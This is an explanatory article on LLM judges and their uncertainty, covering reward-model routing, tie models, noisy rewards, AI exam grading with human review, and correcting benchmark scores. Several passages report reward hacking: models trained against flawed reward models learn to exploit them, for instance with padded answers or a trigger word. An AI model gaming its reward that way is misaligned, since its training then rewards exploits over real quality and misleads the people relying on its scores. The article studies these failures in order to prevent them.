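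Choosing a threshold also means judging how much risk is acceptable, and Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool should make that judgement, not its vendor. In one test, Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, which is probably true for a court filing but may not be for a first search.

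For most pipelines, these results favour having the judge report a verdict and a confidence, then using labelled items to set the threshold in a later layer. A team whose judge returns only text, or that can't afford the labels for calibration, may still have to rely on the prompt. It should check whether the judge follows the prompt's threshold by running the same items at 0.5 and 0.9. The judge isn't following it if it doesn't abstain more at 0.9, or if it gives verdicts at 0.9 on many items it declined at 0.5.

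## A reward model that calls a judge when unsure

Training a language model by reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer it writes, often tens of thousands of them. A reward model produces scores quickly but makes many mistakes on answers unlike those in its training data. A strong LLM judge makes fewer mistakes but takes far longer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. The reward model compares most pairs of answers, and the judge compares the pairs least familiar to the reward model.

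This resembles the cascades described earlier but lacks their guarantees. It also adds the step of converting each verdict into a number for training. The size of that number determines how strongly the verdict changes the model.

### From preferences to a training signal

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers for which somebody has picked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, r, and that

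chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 0.8 means 69%, 2 means 88% and 4.6 means 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so two reward models can give the same answer very different scores and still make identical predictions. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to measure uncertainty about a single answer's score. If several copies of a reward model disagree about that score, the disagreement may reflect uncertainty or just different zero points. The researchers therefore used a pairwise reward model, which takes both answers as input and estimates the difference directly.

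Their training method, RLOO, also needs only differences. The model in training writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its average reward difference from the others:

advantage = sum of differences from the other answers / number of other answers

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose the first of four answers has reward differences of 0.8, 0 and −0.3 from the others. Its advantage is the average of these differences, 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, so the model becomes slightly more likely to write it.

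### Close calls and unfamiliar pairs

Xu and colleagues' reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, produces two numbers for each pair. The first, g, estimates how much better one answer is than the other, and a value near zero means a close call. The second, u, measures how unfamiliar the pair is:

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of 4,096 features that the model computes from the pair. Σ is large for combinations of features that were rare in the training data, and λ is a scaling factor. For a familiar pair, u is close to 1.

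The model estimates the reward difference as g / u, so unfamiliarity moves the estimate closer to a tie. In the example, the difference of 0.8 could come from a g of 1.2 and a u of 1.5.

Whether a pair goes to the judge depends only on u, because the researchers treat uncertainty from close calls as irreducible and uncertainty from unfamiliarity as reducible. A familiar pair therefore stays with the reward model even if g is zero, while an unfamiliar pair goes to the judge even if g is large.

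The separation depends on how good the reward model's features are, though. The model, trained on 6,766 pairs, may give two mathematical proofs nearly equal scores because its features don't capture the error in one of them. The pair would then look like a close call, even though a stronger judge could tell which proof is better. The experiments don't test this, because they compare routing by u with random routing, not with sending the judge the pairs whose g is closest to zero.

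### Better verdicts, slightly better models

The judge was DeepSeek-R1, now an old model. The researchers tested the combination on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which has 11,943 comparisons designed to detect reward models that score responses on style rather than substance. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Reward model alone | Unfamiliar pairs sent | Random pairs sent | All pairs sent |
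|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9% | 87.3 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench | 43% | 87.3 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 68.0 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 68.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |

On RM-Bench, sending 44% of the pairs to the judge achieved about 69% of the possible gain. The remaining gap of 6.2 points comes from the pairs that the reward model kept, so the judge would have been roughly 11 points more accurate on those too. The reward model therefore still made mistakes on familiar pairs. Unfamiliar pairs also took the judge longer. The run took 3,007 seconds with the 44% least familiar pairs sent, compared with 2,615 for the same share of random pairs and 5,642 for all pairs.

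The researchers then used the combination to train Llama 3.1 8B on 19,456 prompts, with four answers, and so six pairs, per prompt. They measured how often its answers beat those of an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. It was 29.8% when they sent the least familiar 18% of pairs to the judge, and 28.5% when they sent a similar number chosen at random.

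Each of these figures has a margin of error of about two points, so the differences could be chance. Sending the judge a random 6% of pairs lowered the win rate to 26.5%. If the judge's verdicts were better than the reward model's, that drop is hard to explain except as noise. Still, routing by unfamiliarity beat random routing at all three thresholds tested, on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a similar test, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

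### Turning a verdict into a number

The judge returns one of three verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. Software converts a tie to a reward difference of 0. For a win, it assigns a confidence p and inverts the Bradley–Terry formula to get a reward difference of log(p / (1 − p)). The paper's method description specifies a confidence close to 100%, but the training runs used a difference of 2, which corresponds to a confidence of about 88%.

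Suppose the software sends the first pair in the example to the judge. The table shows how the first answer's advantage depends on what the judge returns and how the software codes it.

| Treatment of the first pair | Reward difference | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward model's estimate | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Judge picks the first answer, coded at 88% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| Judge picks the first answer, coded at 99% | 4.6 | 1.43 |
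| Judge calls a tie | 0 | −0.10 |
| Judge abstains and the software drops the pair | none | −0.15 |

The judge gives the same verdict in the second and third rows, but the verdict coded at 99% trains the model 2.5 times as strongly. A tie counts as evidence that the two answers are equally good, while an abstention drops the pair, so the average comes from only the other two comparisons.

Using a high coding also conflates how sure the judge is with how much better the answer is. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 4.6 means that 99 people in 100 would prefer the first answer. If only 60 would, the difference should be 0.4, even if the judge has no doubt which answer is better.

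A team could set the coding by measuring how often people agree with the judge on the kind of pair it receives. If they agree 75% of the time, the matching difference is 1.1. DeepSeek-R1's overall accuracy on RM-Bench happens to match the 88% used in training, but its accuracy on the hardest comparisons was 79%, which would give a difference of 1.3.

### Two models for ties

The judge could call a tie, but the Bradley–Terry model has no such outcome, and developers often discard tied pairs before training. Two older extensions keep them. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, a rater declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, α. With d as the true reward difference,

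chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(α − d))

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes ties most common when the answers are close but keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley–Terry:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−d + 2νe^(−d/2))

In both models, reversing the sign of d gives B's chance of winning, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The table shows A's chances of a win, tie and loss when α and ν are set so that equal answers tie half the time.

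| Model | Equal answers | A better by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 50%, none, 50% | 88%, none, 12% |
| Rao–Kupper | 25%, 50%, 25% | 71%, 25%, 4% |
| Davidson | 25%, 50%, 25% | 53%, 39%, 7% |

With either extension, a tie label pulls the two rewards together. If a team instead picks a nominal winner for a tied pair and trains with Bradley–Terry, each of those labels pushes the rewards apart.

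Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both extensions in DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as the answer's reward. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse. With either extension, adding ties didn't lower quality. Quality only matched that of ordinary DPO without the ties, but the trained models stayed closer to their starting point.

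The extensions also helped the models recognise ties. On new translation pairs, a model trained only on clear preferences correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. A model given Rao–Kupper training on both kinds correctly classified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. The researchers chose all the ties using automatic scores rather than human judgments. For translation, they paired the outputs with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure, and for summaries they used the pairs that an earlier model scored most alike.

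### What forced choices do to reward differences

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that removing the tie option also distorts the rewards. In the Rao–Kupper row above, A is better by 2. If raters can't declare a tie and choose at random instead, A wins 71% of the time plus half of the 25% that would have been ties, or about 83%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that win rate gives a difference of 1.6, which keeps A ahead but understates the preference. If raters instead habitually picked the longer answer to break ties, the reward model would also learn to reward length.

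Liu and colleagues correct for random tie-breaking by solving for the true difference during training. On a standard set of human preferences, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained with the correction gave answers that beat those of ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons according to one LLM judge and 54% according to another.

They also trained on explicit ties, but two language models supplied the labels. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model marked 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and the other marked 3,553 (about 2%). People seem to declare ties much more often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that the median tie rate for a pair of chatbots in Chatbot Arena was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. The two datasets have different questions and answers, but the gap is large enough to make the models'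 ties a doubtful substitute for people's.

Ties in human judgments are easier to find in work on images and video. *Reward Lightning* (2026) fits a tie model to people's choices between videos. *SoliReward* (2025) adds ties between good videos to its reward model's training, because a video generator can exploit a reward model that scores one of them too high. *EditReward* (2025) finds pairs of edited images that tie overall because each image is better in a different respect, and includes each pair in the training data twice, with opposite winners. It reports smoother training and more consistent gains on validation data.

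If a model gives each item a single score, two opposite labels on the same pair pull the difference between their scores towards zero, just as a 50% label would. *RENEW* (2026) compared labelling ties 50% with dropping them, for models that learn how simple game worlds behave. The effect was small and its direction varied. The ties came from a program that measured errors exactly, so the result is weak evidence about ties that reflect a person's doubt.

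### Strength of preference and a range of ratings

Some datasets record how strongly the rater preferred the winner. Xu and colleagues used one that gives each preference a strength from 1 to 3, and they multiplied the training loss by that number. Another method sets a margin that the reward difference has to exceed.

Weights and margins act differently as training proceeds. When the reward model already scores the winner 2 points higher, an ordinary label pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.12. A weight of 3 raises the gradient to 0.36, and a margin of 2 raises it to 0.5. Both make a strong preference count for more, but the margin also sets a larger target for the gap between the scores.

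*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. In the earlier example, both answers had a 60% chance of a 7, and otherwise A got an 8 and B got a 6. A wins 64% of the time and ties the other 36%, when both get a 7.

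Training maximises the chance that the winner's rating is strictly higher, so it counts equal ratings as a failure, and the experiments used no human ties. That 36% is therefore not trained as a forecast of human ties. The spread of ratings can still show that the model is unsure, and two separate peaks could show that raters disagree.

On the same 32-billion-parameter model, the new objective was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate than Bradley–Terry across four benchmarks. Using the most likely rating instead of the average lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mostly because it produced ties. The same change also lowered the accuracy of the LLM judges discussed earlier, but by less. Adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" for some answers cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6 to 5.2 points.

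On role-playing conversations, adding a margin to Bradley–Terry was simpler than using the ordinal model and gave much of the same benefit. The overall score was 63.5 for Bradley–Terry, 64.2 for Bradley–Terry with a margin and 64.3 for the ordinal model. The quality labels raised the ordinal model's score to 65.4. A team that has already recorded preference strength could therefore try a margin before changing its reward model.

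### Lowering a doubtful reward or its weight

Calling a judge is not the only use for a reward model's uncertainty. A team can subtract something from doubtful rewards, so that the trained model avoids answers the reward model can't assess. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to subtract if the possible rewards follow a normal curve:

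adjusted reward = mean − variance / (2β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If β is 1, an answer with a mean reward of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 3, which is lower than the 4.25 for an answer with a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 0.5.

The result depends heavily on β. Xu and colleagues trained with a β of 0.01, and with that value the formula would give the first answer −195. Hahami and colleagues warn that the formula can be too pessimistic when β is small, and note that a team can set the two strengths separately. Their paper is theoretical and includes no training runs.

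The alternative is to leave the reward alone but give it less weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for GRPO, a common training method that computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief tip, and a good answer gets a reward of 8 while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20. The mean reward of the four answers is 9, so the good answer's advantage is −0.15 and the padded one's is 1.66. Training would then make the good answer less likely because the padded one's score was too high.

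Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each reward, and answers with a wide range have less influence on the update. They report that, on three preference datasets, the trained model exploited the reward model's errors less than with standard GRPO. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) multiplies each update by the judge's confidence, among other factors, but never lets the weight fall below 0.1, so that the model can still learn from doubtful cases.

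### Noisy and hedged rewards

How much a wrong reward matters depends on whether the trained model can learn to produce the error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and code. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. The average reward is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, so the difference that drives learning is 0.7 instead of 1. In general it is

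J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) confirm that learning breaks down when J reaches zero. Above zero, random errors mostly slow training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best reward fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%, though each figure comes from a single run.

Errors that a model can trigger are far more damaging. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a clean checker. Using a trusted checker at every second training step prevented such collapses, but using it at every tenth step did not.

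Routing by unfamiliarity might need fewer calls than that if the exploit produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. It would not help if the exploit is something the preference data rewarded, such as length, because those answers would resemble the training data. Gupta and Joshi report an encouraging result for targeted checks. When models trained on their own majority votes, supplying correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random.

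A judge can also give more detailed rewards. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, using either true-or-false verdicts on each criterion or ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. With a much weaker judge, ratings produced the better model in only three of eight.

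The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, but they probably helped because they produced fewer identical rewards. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if every answer gets the same reward. A more accurate judge can therefore be less useful for training if it gives more identical rewards.

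Hedged rewards also did better than discarded ones in a study that Gupta and Joshi review. The study used a tool to check the answers a model had voted for, and at most 39% of the answers the tool approved were correct. Using the tool's results to adjust each vote's weight improved training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to filter out answers made training worse.

### When the judge gives no reward

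When a judge abstains, the software must either leave the answer out or give it a reward. Suppose a judge marks two answers right and one wrong, and abstains on a fourth. If the software records the abstention as a reward of 0, the fourth answer gets an advantage of −0.67, the same as if the judge had marked it wrong. The trained model then learns to avoid answers the judge can't assess.

The effect could spread well beyond those answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not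 reveal the loss. The judge in that case gave wrong verdicts rather than abstaining, but if the software records a judge's abstention as zero, the model in training receives the same signal as it would from a rejection.

Leaving the answer out avoids that lesson, but then the model learns nothing from it. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar choice for answers that hit the length limit before finishing. Penalising them adds noise to the rewards, and leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. Before training, a team can count its judge's abstentions by topic. If they cluster in one topic, the team needs another source of rewards there, because neither scoring those answers zero nor leaving them out will teach the model to answer those questions well.

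## Exam grading: which AI scores go to a human

An exam board has to give every student a mark, whereas a developer can leave an answer out of training if no judge can score it. If software grades first, the board needs a rule for which scores go to a person. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich tested such rules on handwritten calculus and chemistry exams. The strictest rules let the AI award credit but never refuse it. That protected students from harsh AI grading but left many marks too high.

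### A gap between two scores

Testing bodies were deciding which essays needed another reading long before language models could grade them. Each rater gives a score without stating any confidence, and a gap between two scores is the sign of doubt. On the GMAT, a business school admission test, each essay gets two ratings, one of which can come from software. If the ratings differ by more than one point, a third rater, always human, adjudicates, according to Siegert and Guo's *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment*.

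The GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, used software only to check human essay scores. According to *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014), one person and a program called e-rater each scored the essay. If there was no discrepancy between their scores, the person's score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and the mark was the average of the two human scores. If those two scores differed by more than a point, a third person read it. For example, if the first person gave 4, e-rater gave 2 and the second person gave 3, the mark was 3.5. E-rater's score affected the mark only by triggering the second reading.

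A less accurate automated check can improve the final marks, but it makes more work for human graders. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* deliberately biased the program, which raised the need for adjudication by 5% to 8%. Agreement with all-human scoring also rose, presumably because more essays got a second human reading.

A person still had to read every GRE essay. Texas saves more work on its state school tests by having software score every response and sending only some to people, whose scores are final. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million reading and writing responses, of which 28.2% went to human scorers. Some were unusual, for instance in their vocabulary, and some had confidence scores in the lowest tenth. The agency also picked about 10% at random to check both the software and the human scorers. The Texas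 Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 a year later.

### The filter, step by step

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used GPT-5 to grade 342 students' answers to the open-ended questions. It followed the same rubric as the teaching assistants, whose marks the researchers treated as correct. The rubric divided each question into small items, nearly all worth one point, which made more than 6,000 decisions in total. The filter worked as follows:

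1. GPT-5 scores every item for every student, and software converts each score to a number from 0 to 1.
2. If the score is below a credit threshold, t, the item goes to a person.
3. A statistical model estimates what score to expect from that student on that item.
4. If the actual score differs from the expected one by more than a risk limit, r, the item goes to a person. Otherwise GPT-5's score stands.

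The expected score comes from item response theory, a standard method in exam research:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.9 for a strong student. If GPT-5 awards the point, the difference is 0.1 and the score stands. If it gives zero, the difference is 0.9 and a person reviews the answer. In one real case, a strong student made a sign error and then continued correctly. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later work but GPT-5 didn't, and the filter flagged GPT-5's scores.

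The statistical model estimates each student's ability and each item's difficulty from GPT-5's own scores, because a real exam would have no human marks yet. It therefore detects surprising scores, which are not always the wrong ones. If GPT-5 misread the same kind of sketch in every exam and gave it zero, the item would look difficult, and the model would predict those zeros and fail to detect the error.

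| Credit threshold | Risk limit | Scores accepted | R² with human totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 81% | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | About 30% | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in one set of totals that the other set accounts for. The researchers considered an R² of 0.85 good enough for low-stakes feedback but not for an important exam.

### Only in the student's favour

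With a credit threshold of 0, a zero from the AI can stand if the model expects a zero. Any higher threshold sends every zero to a person, so the AI's grade can stand only when it gives the student credit. In the calculus exam, the exact threshold above 0 made little difference because GPT-5 gave whole points in 92% of cases. GPT-5 awarded roughly 40% of the available points, so this rule alone would send about 60% of the decisions to people, which is most of the 70% they had to grade under the strictest setting.

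The researchers chose this rule because earlier studies had found that AI graders were more likely to reject correct work than to accept incorrect work. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) measured its effects in more detail. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, graded 13,616 answers from 296 students. The table shows the results for the credit threshold without a risk limit.

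| Credit threshold | Scores accepted | Accepted scores too low | Accepted scores too high | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 24% | 14% | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 11% | 25% | +0.08 |
| 1 | 27% | 0% | 20% | +0.12 |

A threshold of 0.5 mainly changed the direction of the errors. The share of accepted scores that exactly matched the human ones rose only from 62% to 64%. A threshold of 1 accepts only the AI's full marks, which can't be too low, so the 0% rate of too-low scores follows from the rule. One in five of those full marks was too high, by an average of about 0.6 points on parts worth 1.3 points on average.

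Yet R² at that threshold was about 0.98. The totals count only accepted parts, so a student with 20 accepted parts will nearly always outscore one with five, even if some marks are wrong. This inflates R², and it probably inflates the 0.95 in the calculus study too. An exam board should check the error rate among accepted scores before relying on R².

Without the filter, the average chemistry student would have lost about 3.7 of the exam's 60 points. With a threshold of 0.5, the student would have gained about 1.7, assuming people marked the rest correctly. The error is smaller, but undeserved points for some students can still push others below a grade boundary, because universities in German-speaking countries often set the boundaries after seeing how everyone did.

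Generous errors are also harder to find, because students rarely complain about them. In one case, o4-mini gave full marks for a chemical equation whose charges didn't balance. Appeals mostly reveal harsh marks. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the scores went up when Dallas schools had Texas test responses rescored. The schools chose which responses to submit, so that share is not an error rate for the whole test.

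Newer AI graders may be lenient rather than harsh. GPT-5 gave the calculus students an average of 7.89 points, compared with 7.35 from the teaching assistants. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human totals on handwritten exams, but the AI's marks were on average 0.68 points too high, out of 20. When the AI is too generous, a rule that sends only low scores to a human picks the wrong scores to check. In the Claude Code study, a person reviewed every grade, which avoided this problem but gave up much of the saving.

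Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimated that grading the 296 exams by hand cost about $2,250. With the AI handling half the work, it would cost about $1,225, including $100 for the AI. Scanning the exams took another $1,400 of senior staff time, which is more than the saving, though many departments already scan their exams. The estimate also assumes that reviewing half the answers takes half the time. It could take longer, because the filter leaves people with the wrong and partly correct answers, which are usually slower to mark than perfect ones.

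### Escalating to a larger model

Doubtful scores can go to a larger model before they go to a person. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at Khan Academy, an education non-profit, on 2,100 yes-or-no decisions about whether students had shown they understood a mathematical idea. Three experts had judged each decision. Each cascade paired a small model, which stated its confidence, with a larger one from the same company. The table shows each arrangement's agreement with the expert majority (kappa) and its approximate cost per 1,000 decisions.

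| Models | Escalated | Small alone | Cascade | Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.783, $1.64 | 0.802, $2.30 | 0.819, $9.49 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.677, $0.30 | 0.763, $3.50 | 0.770, $6.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 13% | 0.740, $0.39 | 0.783, $1.10 | 0.810, $5.59 |

The Claude cascade cost 76% less than using Opus for everything, and the drop in agreement with the experts was small enough to be due to chance. A team should also compare a cascade with other companies' small models, because all three cascades look good when each is compared only with its own large model. The GPT cascade agreed with the experts slightly less than Haiku alone did, and cost twice as much. The Gemini cascade matched Haiku's agreement with the experts at about two thirds of the cost, even though Gemini Flash-Lite's confidence was the least informative of the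 three small models'.

The experts were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213. Haiku's average confidence was 0.909 on the unanimous decisions and 0.833 on the split ones. GPT-5.4 nano's fell from 0.824 to 0.769, while Gemini Flash-Lite's fell only slightly, from 0.994 to 0.980. Gemini used only three confidence values in all 2,100 decisions, which left few useful places to set a threshold. Haiku was also less confident on decisions that took the experts longer.

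Confidence was much less useful when the experts disagreed. Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 on unanimous decisions but 0.620 on split ones, and Gemini's fell from 0.720 to 0.512, about chance. Haiku's confidence could help find contested decisions, but it only weakly predicted which of Haiku's verdicts on those decisions would match the majority.

### Ambiguity in the answer

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, added a measure of the answer's ambiguity to the model's confidence. They had GPT-OSS-20B mark 4,562 short answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. They then took a tenth of the answers, grouped those with similar wording, and checked how consistently people had marked each group. A new answer counted as highly ambiguous if it resembled a group in which people had marked half the answers correct and half incorrect.

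A second program combined this ambiguity measure with the answer's length and three familiar confidence signals: stated confidence, verdict probability and repeated votes. The model's accuracy was 70.4% overall, but about 90% on the answers that remained after the least certain 40% went to people. Including ambiguity lowered the average squared error of the combined confidence from 0.172 to 0.138.

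However, the measure may capture more than ambiguity. "The plant needs light" and "the plant needs no light" have similar wording, so they could fall into the same group and get opposite marks, though neither is ambiguous. Each answer also had only one human label, so the researchers could not check whether people disagreed about the answers the measure picked out.

Some of the gain may not require human review. Suppose the model is right on 70 of 100 answers, including 54 of the 60 it keeps. It is then right on only 16 of the other 40, so reversing those 40 verdicts would make 24 of them right. The combined program apparently learned where the model tends to be wrong, and a team could use that to correct some marks automatically.

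### What another reader can add

The layered cost rule favours escalation only if the next reader does better on the same items, which is least certain when the items are contested. When three experts split two to one, an expert picked at random from the three agrees with the majority only 67% of the time. Larger models have trouble with such items too. On the 139 decisions that Haiku escalated, Opus raised kappa from 0.211 to 0.471, still far below its overall 0.819.

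A human grader can add more by looking at pages the AI didn't see. In the calculus exam, GPT-5 saw only the pages meant for each question, but some students had written answers elsewhere or attached extra sheets. A teaching assistant who leafs through the whole booklet can find those answers.

When an answer is a close call, extra readings help mainly if the final mark can fall between two levels. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that low-confidence responses are often on the border between two score points. For essays, Texas can add two raters' scores, so a 1 and a 2 become a middle mark of 3 out of 6. On a question worth a single point, another reader can only break the tie between 0 and 1.

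People can also settle what the rubric leaves open. Before grading the chemistry exam, the instructor and a teaching assistant together marked about 20 answers to each question. They recorded unusual solutions and how many points each deserved, and added new cases as they came up. One decision then applied to every student who gave the same kind of answer. If each case had gone to a different reviewer, similar answers could have received different scores even if every reviewer had made a reasonable choice.

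### Reviewers who see the AI's score

A reviewer who sees the AI's score before grading may stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by asking 1,339 Greek teachers to regrade an exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. The exercise came with a list showing which of its five answers were right, so the fair score was easy to work out. In one version the fair score was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and in the other it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

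A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points when the score supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the error was 22% larger for the AI. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

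Every teacher saw a score, so the experiment can't show how far off they would have been without one. Some may have given a weak student extra points out of kindness. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, included a group that saw no AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more wrong decisions than people who didn't. Among those who saw only its label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and people recruited online 76%.

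The one-sided rule relies on people to correct the AI's harsh scores, but Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected harsh scores less when they believed an AI had given them. The rule may therefore protect students less if the reviewer can see the AI's zero. The same applies when the next layer is another model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that including an earlier, low score in a judge's prompt makes the judge less independent, though the prompts also mentioned previous attempts, so the score may not be the only cause.

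Texas avoids anchoring by hiding the software's score from its human scorers. A pipeline can instead show the AI's score after the reviewer has given their own, but the reviewer may then ignore it. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a test of this approach at a Ghanaian organisation that recruits teachers. Evaluators graded application essays, saw GPT-4's grade and then chose a final one. They overrode GPT-4 in most cases, and seeing its grades did not significantly improve hiring. When GPT-4's grades alone decided who got an interview, the share of applicants eventually hired rose by about 11 percentage points.

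A pipeline can use both scores without asking the reviewer to weigh them. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining the human and machine scores on GRE essays by formula, instead of using the machine only as a check. The reviewer grades without seeing the machine's score, and software then weights each score by how reliable its source has been on similar answers.

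## Benchmark scores: correcting the total instead of the verdicts

A benchmark usually reports only the share of a model's answers that are correct, so a single wrong verdict matters less than it does in an exam, where a wrong mark harms a student. The judge can therefore mark every answer "pass" or "fail", even when it is unsure, and the team can correct the total afterwards if it knows how often the judge passes wrong answers and fails correct ones. The team then reports the uncertainty once, as an interval around the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate the corrected score and the interval. The correction needs human labels, and in many cases those labels alone give a better estimate.

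### Two error rates

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct answers,

raw pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts correct answers that pass, and the second counts incorrect answers that slip through. Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

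θ = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge passes 270 of the 300 correct answers and 210 of the 700 incorrect ones, so the raw pass rate is 48%. The corrected score is (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.6, or 30%.

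This judge overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above it. At 75%, the two kinds of error cancel. The gaps between models are also smaller in the raw scores, so a true improvement of 10 points shows up as 6.

### How wide the interval is

The team has to estimate the two rates from a calibration set. Suppose people grade a random 200 of the model's answers and find 60 correct and 140 incorrect. The judge passes 54 of the 60 and fails 98 of the 140, which gives the rates in the example. The judge also grades 1,000 other answers and passes 48% of them.

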